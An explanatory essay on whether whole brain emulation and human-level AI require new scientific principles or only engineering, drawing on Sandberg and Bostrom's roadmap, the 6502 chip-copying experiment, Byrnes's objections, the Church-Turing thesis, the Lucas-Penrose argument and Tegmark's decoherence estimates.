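# Whether brain emulation and human-level AI need new scientific principles or only engineering

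## What would it mean for these goals to need only engineering?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces the brain's outputs by reproducing the causes and effects inside it. Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do, by whatever internal means. Some researchers think better measurement, more computing power and more money would be enough to reach either goal. Others think science still lacks a necessary principle, such as how brains store memories or how a machine could learn as people do.

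In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) wrote that emulation would take very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough", while AI that borrows loosely from the brain might have to wait for a few more basic principles. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum ends up sceptical in his 2022 article *Everything and More*. He repeats the point that emulation is attractive because it need not rely on a conceptual breakthrough, but adds in a footnote that this assumes neuroscience needs no such breakthrough to make sense of the brain's wiring.

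People argue about AI in much the same way. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual term for roughly human-level AI) may have arrived or be close. Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

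### Brains and language models

A neuron, or nerve cell, adds up the signals that reach it and, once the total crosses a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. This transmission typically takes about a millisecond, according to Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*. The review *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems* gives round numbers for the human brain of 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or up to 100 trillion synapses.

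A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for a roundworm and for the fruit fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) describes the connectome as a large table in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The table omits much that a working model would need, including the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell.

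A wiring diagram also shows the brain at only one moment. Activity leaves lasting changes in neurons and synapses, and neuroscientists call these changes, and the rules that govern them, plasticity. Neuromodulators, which are chemical signals such as dopamine and serotonin, also alter how neurons respond. They can spread through the tissue without a synapse and reach many cells at once, and their effects last for seconds, minutes or longer, according to the review *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*. Two brains with the same wiring could therefore behave differently from one minute to the next.

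A large language model is an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units in layers. Biological neurons loosely inspired the units, but the network does not copy any actual brain. Each connection between units has a numerical weight. In pre-training, the network predicts the next word in a passage across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve the network's predictions. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct sum or working code. No one writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question.

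### Emulation and simulation

A language model can imitate a person's writing, which raises the question of how an imitation differs from a copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. The word comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing what the other machine's processor and memory do, without modelling the electronics.

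In a footnote they define the distinction formally. A system S has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system T has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. T simulates S if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. T emulates S if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes systems that get the right outputs from the wrong update rule through a cleverly chosen G. A quartz watch, for instance, only simulates a pendulum clock. They show the same time on a shelf, but not on a rolling ship, where the motion disturbs only the clock.

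A strict reading of the definition probably excludes every brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's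 brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. Human-level AI does not have to meet this standard, since a machine that did a person's work by very different means would still count.

Success at emulation also comes in degrees, which Sandberg and Bostrom arrange as a ladder.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
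| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution, three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each low-level object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
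| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the person |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The original person continues as the emulation |

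Level 3 is the first at which an emulation runs, and the levels before it are milestones. At level 5, an emulated animal should be recognisable to someone who knew it. Sandberg and Bostrom set levels 6a to 6c aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and they leave open how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. Uploading means emulating a particular person's brain to reproduce that person's mind, so it needs at least level 6b, and anyone hoping to survive the process needs 6c. Level 3 or 4 might be enough for a clinician who wants to test drugs. People who call emulation an engineering problem may mean different levels, and the claim is far easier to defend for the lower ones.

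### Five things that could be missing

The phrase "no theoretical breakthrough" is vague, because several kinds of knowledge could be missing. The most radical gap would be in physics. Brains might depend on a law or effect that nobody has discovered, or that no computer can reproduce.

A more ordinary gap is a missing component model, a rule for how one part of the brain, such as a neuron or synapse, changes from moment to moment. Such rules exist for many parts. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, a 2026 study of the developing rat neocortex, uses the Tsodyks-Markram model, a standard set of equations for a synapse. A few parameters set how strong the synapse's effect is, how fast the effect fades, and how the synapse weakens and recovers under repeated use. The study represents a neuromodulator by changing those parameters. A rule like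 this can fail because its form is wrong, which is a gap in science, or because nobody has measured the parameter values for the synapse in question, which is a shortage of data. Participants in the dispute often fail to distinguish the two. A wiring map cannot be simulated without rules for its parts, which is why the footnote in *Everything and More* is so important.

A theory of the whole would explain how the parts together produce thought, memory or behaviour. Someone could have correct equations for every neuron in a network and still not know why the network recognises faces. The case for emulating a brain without understanding it depends on distinguishing knowledge of the parts from a theory of the whole.

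For AI, the more relevant gap is a missing design idea, meaning an insight into how to build a system with some ability, whether or not brains work that way. One example of a design idea is the transformer, the network layout behind most leading AI models. Its "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning. A design idea must also be possible to carry out. Bostrom mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent given enough computing power, but adds that the amount required is physically impossible. AIXI therefore does not turn superintelligence into an engineering problem, because a machine that can be built needs a different idea.

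The last requirement is the means to build: instruments, measurements, computers, trained people, money, and an organisation to coordinate them. Brain emulation is short of trained people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

A goal needs only engineering, then, when only the means to build it are missing and the builders could recognise success. The second condition matters because engineers work by trial and correction, which requires them to tell a better attempt from a worse one.

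In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress was easier to measure in emulation than in AI, which offered no clear measure of how much work remained. Neither field has since settled how to measure this. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that brain emulation still lacks standard criteria for evaluating a model. A model's behaviour alone can mislead. In 2026 enthusiasts posted videos of a virtual fly brain, based on the Janelia research campus's connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its maker said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. Mineault examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

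There are many tests of AI, but no agreement on which of them would show that it has reached human level. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded to this omission by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One of these was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so the result on even a single benchmark can depend on the set-up. Definitions in terms of work are easier to apply. Bostrom cites a survey that asked about machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well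 as a typical human, and employers could check whether a machine meets that standard.

### The bomb, fusion and flight

The fission bomb fits the definition closely. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Experiments in early 1939 showed that each split releases more than one neutron on average, enough in principle for a chain reaction. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small mass of uranium-235. The remaining work was mostly producing the material and bringing it together fast enough, which took the United States until July 1945 and cost about two billion dollars.

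Even so, the work was not purely engineering. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors fissions spontaneously too often for the gun-like mechanism they had planned. They had to turn to implosion, until then a side project, in which shaped explosives squeeze the metal inward. The discovery did not overturn the physics behind the bomb, and everyone still knew what would count as success.

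A goal that needs only engineering can still take many decades to reach, as fusion power shows. Physicists fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory in 1934, and the United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. A few years later John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay that way, for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses. The principle was known and the goal was easy to measure, but no one has built a fusion power station. In December 2022, seventy years after the bomb, the National Ignition Facility in California got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of 2.05 megajoules, but firing the lasers took some 300 megajoules from the grid.

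A critic could reply, with some justification, that fusion was never purely an engineering problem. The hot fuel proved turbulent and unstable in ways that early designers had not foreseen, and engineers still size reactors partly by formulas fitted to the performance of earlier machines. The gaps in plasma theory delayed fusion power by decades but did not put its basic principle in doubt.

By contrast, Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flights in December 1903, before anyone had a complete theory of how a wing produces lift. Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of the thin layer of air next to a surface in 1904, but a practical theory of finite wings only at the end of the First World War. The Wrights did have a design idea, which was to let the pilot control roll, pitch and yaw by twisting the wings and moving an elevator and a rudder. They also had their own data. After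 their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings, which taught them how each shape behaved but not why it behaved that way.

Under a literal reading of the definition, flight in 1903 needed more than engineering because the theory of the whole was missing, yet the Wrights flew. "Missing" should therefore cover only what a particular route to the goal requires, since careful measurement can sometimes substitute for a theory. Advocates of brain emulation are counting on this kind of substitution, with measured parts in place of a theory of thought, but they do not yet have a tool comparable to the Wrights' wind tunnel. The Wrights could test a wing and measure its lift the same day, whereas as of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90% of the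 individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

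## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out the standard version of the hope that measuring a brain's parts could replace a theory of thought. In their account, an emulation needs a database and a set of rules. The database holds low-level facts about one brain, including the shape of each neuron and the position, size and type of each synapse. The rules are models of the brain's parts, and each model needs only the part's current state and incoming signals. A computer that repeatedly applied the rules to the database would pass through the same kinds of states as the brain, even if no one could explain why those states amounted to thinking.

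Sandberg and Bostrom use neurons that fire in rhythm to illustrate how someone could know the brain's parts without understanding the whole. Suppose the brain uses such rhythms to join the features of an object into one concept. A correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce the rhythm even if its builders did not know that the rhythm mattered.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson had already compared emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses or cells. Hanson thought that a "good enough" model of each unit would make the whole brain behave the same way in general, though not in every detail. He later told the journalist John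 Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that builders need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals.

Bostrom described the procedure in 2014. Technicians would freeze a brain or turn it into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and image them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections from the images. Researchers would then combine this map with a mathematical model of each type of neuron and run the result on a supercomputer. Bostrom thought the technology would probably produce a distorted, roughly human mind before it could preserve anyone's beliefs and personality, and that partial results would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI even earlier.

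The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the reasoning into a formal argument, which in slightly simplified wording runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of a human brain would be an AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something keeps people from using that capacity.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws. Some critics think the brain does something no ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same process. A non-physical mind that steers the brain would be a more serious obstacle. Chalmers sees little evidence for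 one but does not consider the matter entirely settled. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and leaves aside whether the emulation would be conscious.

Chalmers defends the second premise, the one about engineering, partly by pointing to the steady progress of science and partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and so can emulate any machine. But the argument from physics shows only that emulation is possible in principle. People who modelled every particle in a brain would not need to understand neurons, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the computing power for a model at the quantum level may never be available. A practical emulation has to be coarser, and its builders have to know which details to leave out.

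### Six assumptions

The roadmap lists eight assumptions behind this shortcut. Two are philosophical and matter mainly for whether an emulation would have a mind. The other six concern whether the emulation would work.

| Assumption | Condition | Science or building? |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer could in principle calculate the brain's activity, or anything it could not calculate makes no difference to behaviour | Science |
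| Non-organicism | Builders need to understand the parts and their interactions, but not the whole brain | Science, though logic settles much of it |
| Scale separation | At some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave correctly | Science |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | Science for the form of the rules, building for the measurements |
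| Simulation tractability | A computer that people can actually build could run the model | Building, once scientists know the level of detail |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body | Science, but more building could make up for a wrong answer |

Non-organicism follows almost automatically if the other five assumptions hold, though it sounds like the boldest of the six. When the rules for the parts are complete and correct, running them reproduces what the parts do together. The difficulty is finding the right parts and rules without a theory of what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some grasp of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test their models. Sandberg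 and Bostrom expect this knowledge to stop far short of an explanation of thought. Their claim in the roadmap is therefore that emulation needs little understanding of the whole, which is weaker than the slogan that it needs none.

The assumption most likely to make emulation fail is scale separation, the idea that the brain can be modelled at one level without tracking all the detail below it. A physicist can predict how patterns in a laser beam grow and decay without following any single atom, and a computer's logic doesn't depend on the exact currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "an important issue to be determined" whether the brain has a cut-off of this kind, and where, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible without one. Hanson expected the stability of brain states against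 small disturbances to guarantee that a good enough model exists, but he added that it might be hard to find. Experimenters can influence an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which is some reason for caution about the assumption.

The assumptions must also all hold at the same level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that finer models need more computing power and coarser ones need more understanding. Physicists already know the rules for atoms, but no computer could run them for a whole brain. Almost any computer could run a model of interacting brain regions, but nobody knows what rules to give it. Emulation needs only engineering if some level in between has parts simple enough to model and few enough to simulate, and if scientists already know which level that is, which they do not yet.

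Brain-centredness matters less, because builders could add more of the body to the model if they turned out to need it. Leaving it out could still harm the uploads. Hanson expected most early uploads with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion to go mad or attempt suicide.

Sandberg and Bostrom hold their list to a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who says that anyone proposing an untried technology should identify its untested assumptions and design experiments to reduce the uncertainty. They expect attempts at emulation to provide some of this testing, since a false assumption should cause a large discrepancy between model and brain.

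### A microprocessor copied from photographs

People have already copied one complicated information-processing device in roughly this way. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip, the 6507, ran the Atari games console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 removed the 6507's epoxy casing with chemicals and photographed the silicon under a light microscope. The team then used software and human labelling to produce the chip's connectome, a list of 3,510 transistors and every connection between them.

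A simulator based on that list calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It uses the wiring list as its database and the behaviour of a transistor as its update rule. The simulated chip runs *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, although too slowly for anyone to play them for long. Copying the wiring reproduced abilities such as adding two numbers and drawing a gorilla, so the simulator's makers did not have to program them in.

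Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then treated the simulated chip as a laboratory animal with three behaviours, one for each game, to test whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how it worked. Engineers already fully understand the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses the decoded signals to switch on the circuits that do arithmetic or move data, and repeats the cycle.

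First they destroyed each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists destroy or disable pieces of brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were needed for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which have no special connection with any game, so an experimenter who called some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors would be mistaken.

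Other methods produced results that looked just as meaningful. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image, but none of the example transistors directly helped set that brightness. Granger causality, a statistical test of which regions influence which others, correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For *Pitfall*, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording condensed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both findings were true, but the researchers learned little from them about how the chip computes.

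The experiment is a limited test of neuroscience, because the chip only started three games and Jonas and Kording mostly used established methods of the kind that graduate students learn. But its results are fairly encouraging for copying a brain without understanding it. The working copy of the chip came before the analyses and did not depend on them, and the analyses failed even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording describe the chip's connectome as the crucial first step towards a reliable simulation of the whole chip.

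Still, the team that copied the chip knew a great deal before they started. They knew that a transistor has three terminals, and that the voltage at one controls whether current flows between the other two. All 3,510 transistors were of one physical type and followed the same deterministic rule. The team also knew which features of the chip to record, and could throw away the epoxy because it plays no part in the computing. The chip is also digital. Its designers gave it scale separation by making one range of voltages count as a one and another as a zero, so small errors in the model die out before they can spread.

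Brains offer much less of this. Jonas and Kording note that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, with a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse, and that a typical neuron has many times more inputs than a transistor. When they wrote, no technique could reconstruct a neuron's input-output rule along with its wiring. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that neuroscientists might be reasonably satisfied with their understanding of a single neuron, thanks to the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for its electrical behaviour. The article doubts whether the brain has modules like a chip's, but someone copying a brain from the parts up would not need to identify any. Jonas and Kording also warn that spikes, though they look roughly digital, only approximately describe what a cell does, since chemicals also spread outside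 the synapses and a neuron's input branches may do computing of their own.

The 6502 also differs from a brain in a way that matters for copying a particular person. Every working 6502 has the same design, and the games come on separate cartridges that a computer can read exactly. A person's memories and skills are stored in the same tissue that does the processing, and the tissue changes as it works. The 6502 is thus good evidence that an emulation can reproduce what all members of a type have in common, but weaker evidence for level 5 on the roadmap's ladder, the emulation of an individual brain.

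### Errors that nobody can locate

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts that a brain could be emulated without being understood. He imagines the software of such an emulation as an immense list of neurons, giving each one's properties, the neurons it connects to and the types of synapse between them. He thinks a more promising alternative would resemble an unusually complicated machine-learning program. People would understand its learning algorithms, and only the tables of numbers holding one person's experience, beliefs and desires would remain unreadable. Both plans begin with mapping a human brain's wiring, which Byrnes supports. Despite his doubts, he would prefer the first plan to succeed, because people would find it hard to modify an emulation that nobody understood into something more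 powerful and dangerous.

The first version would surely fail, and he objects that until the simulation reproduces the brain's behaviour, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". The error could be in the scan or in a rule for some type of cell, or the model could lack a process that nobody thought to include. Someone with only a list of parts could not look for the faulty circuit, because they would not know what each circuit was supposed to do.

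Byrnes contrasts his examples with a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be largely isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already exploit this isolation, and Hanson expects scientists to understand in detail how individual brain cells signal within a thousand years at most.

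One of Byrnes's counterexamples is the release of milk in nursing mothers. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades trying to find out how the cells coordinate their firing, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A 2008 computer model finally reproduced the pulses. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and both chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A model with only the standard parts would not have produced the pulses. The work took this long even though the cells were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

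In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid it in future, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or only after days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that found two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex, part of the brain's folded outer layer. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed these neurons depend only on their last few seconds of input might be unable to make sense of its measurements.

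Byrnes also mentions the roughly thirty neurons that produce rhythms in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named this circuit as one of the few whose models were not far simpler than the circuit itself. Byrnes quotes a later book, *The Idea of the Brain*, which says that decades of mapping, recording and modelling have not fully revealed how the circuit's functions emerge, though he says he has not checked this account. This is weaker evidence than the milk reflex, since the book's complaint is mainly about a missing explanation, which an emulation is not supposed to need.

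The oddity of some parts makes Byrnes suspect that the brain has about as many kinds of strange part as kinds of circuit. In the thalamus, for instance, some synapses join three neurons, one of which sends its output through its dendrites. Advocates of copying tend to assume instead that a few cell types make up a vast number of circuits, which would make the cells quicker to study. Byrnes puts the number of distinct circuits at no more than the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify everything in the body. If he is right, copying the brain without a theory of its circuits would save little work. But the limited number of genes suggests that the list of parts is finite too, and the difficulty of working through a long list is different from that of lacking a scientific principle.

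Byrnes was responding to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue published the day before, whose participants included Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the researcher known as davidad. One participant sets out a common argument for ignoring slow chemistry. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can travel little further than across a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and so must happen at the cell's membrane. This argument is a good guide to half a second of thought. But an emulation must also get right what the animal will do tomorrow, which the argument does not cover, as the taste example shows.

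The participants also propose a way to find errors. Laboratories can grow brain organoids, which are small clumps of living human neurons, and record the activity of a whole organoid. They can then slice and scan it, build a model from the scan alone, and check whether the model reproduces the recorded activity. A more demanding test is possible with small animals. Researchers could teach a worm where to forage, emulate it, and check whether the emulation retains what the worm learned.

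Tests of this kind answer much of Byrnes's objection. If a recording covers every cell, researchers can feed each model neuron the signals that its living counterpart received and compare the responses. They can then trace a faulty rule to a particular cell without a theory of the whole brain. If anyone had run such a test on the oxytocin neurons, it would have shown cells firing in bursts that their known inputs could not explain, but it would not have identified the missing input. Someone would still have had to discover that dendrites release the hormone, which is a scientific discovery even though it concerns only the brain's parts. A one-hour recording would also fail to reveal a process that takes eight hours.

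The participants see other weaknesses in their plan. An organoid has no behaviour against which to judge whether its model is good enough. One participant also fears "endless parameter-fiddling", in which researchers adjust a model with many free values until it fits the data closely for the wrong reasons. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not single out one set of values as correct. More varied experiments can reduce the problem, because a model with the wrong causal mechanisms tends to fail under conditions researchers did not fit it to.

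The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to try this on, because it has only 302 neurons. Byrnes's understanding in 2023 was that nobody could yet reproduce all of its behaviour from its parts. But he did not consider this decisive, partly because davidad, who had worked on emulating the worm, was still hopeful about emulating people.

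## Could physics or the limits of computation rule it out?

Any plan to run a brain in software assumes that a computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least the part that affects behaviour. If this is false, better scanners and faster chips will never be enough. Human-level AI depends less on this assumption, because a machine could do a person's work without copying how the brain works, but some critics think there are mathematical obstacles to it too.

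### What a computer can calculate

The usual defence of the assumption starts from an idea that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the mid-1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common version, which is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A procedure is effective if a clerk could follow it with pencil and paper, without any insight. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. An ordinary computer can do anything a Turing machine can until it runs out of memory.

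A brain might do something that no clerk could do by following rules, so emulation also relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can compute. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguishes this thesis from the mathematical one, observes that the original arguments support only the mathematical thesis, and defends a modest version of the physical thesis. The physical thesis is a claim about nature, so mathematics alone cannot prove it. A physical process whose results no program could reproduce would refute it, but nobody has found one.

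Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even if the thesis is true, it does not show that emulating a brain is feasible. For example, a program could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation, but no computer anyone could build would finish the calculation.

A common objection is that brains are analog, with quantities that vary smoothly, while computers use discrete numbers. In theory, a machine that used infinitely precise quantities could compute things a Turing machine cannot. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are too noisy to use such precision. A value stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or six decibels per bit, so adding a few bits makes the rounding error smaller than the brain's own noise. Recordings of electrical activity in brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts.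 If the signal is a hundred times the noise, seven bits are enough to represent it.

### Gödel's theorem

A clear example of a human ability that no Turing machine could have would show that ordinary computers cannot do everything the human mind can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics provides such an example, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. Jason Megill traces the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

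Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from fixed assumptions by fixed rules. For any consistent system S that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved it, S would have proved something false. So S cannot prove the sentence, which means that the sentence is true. Lucas reasoned as follows:

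1. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic has fixed assumptions and operations, so it corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never prove the Gödel sentence of S.
3. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas thought he could defeat any proposed machine this way.

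Penrose's 1994 version applies the argument to one's own reasoning. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that F captures all my reasoning. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But under that same assumption, I can prove only what F′ can prove, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This contradiction is supposed to show that no such F exists.

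The standard reply is that people do not know they are consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that S is consistent. If S describes the person's own reasoning, Gödel's second theorem implies that this reasoning cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

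Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, while people with inconsistent beliefs do not come to believe arbitrary claims, such as that they live on Mars. But a contradiction could lie too deep in someone's beliefs for them to draw conclusions from it. Mathematicians have also collectively missed errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody exposed its flaw until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose limits his claim to truths that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", a category that the computer scientist Drew McDermott found far too vague.

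The philosopher Paul Benacerraf found another gap in the argument. Constructing a Gödel sentence requires understanding the system thoroughly, and people might be machines too complicated for any of them to understand that well. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. The second possibility would not rule out emulation. The argument is even weaker against human-level AI, which only has to match the mathematics that people actually do.

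### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must use physics that no computer can reproduce. A quantum computer would not be enough, because it can calculate only what a Turing machine can, though sometimes much faster. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose looked for the missing physics in microtubules, which are hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. According to their theory, known as Orch OR, the proteins enter a quantum superposition, a combined state of several possibilities, and an undiscovered effect of gravity ends the superposition in a way no algorithm could predict. They propose that each such event produces a moment of consciousness.

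Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. If a neuron were both firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane, and a single collision with any of them would destroy the superposition. The superposition would therefore last roughly 1/(NΛ), where N is the number of ions and Λ is how often each one collides. For microtubules, he considered a travelling electrical disturbance with a charge of about a thousand electrons, and calculated the effect of the nearest ion outside the tube.

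| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Collisions destroy a superposition of a firing and a resting neuron | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A nearby ion's electric field destroys the same superposition | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The nearest ion destroys a superposition in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| A disturbance crosses a short microtubule | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A neuron fires | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| A person speaks, thinks or moves | 10⁻² to 1 |

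On these figures, the disturbance would take about five million times as long to cross the microtubule as a superposition there would last. Tegmark adds that even a longer-lived quantum process elsewhere in the brain would decohere as soon as it affected the neurons.

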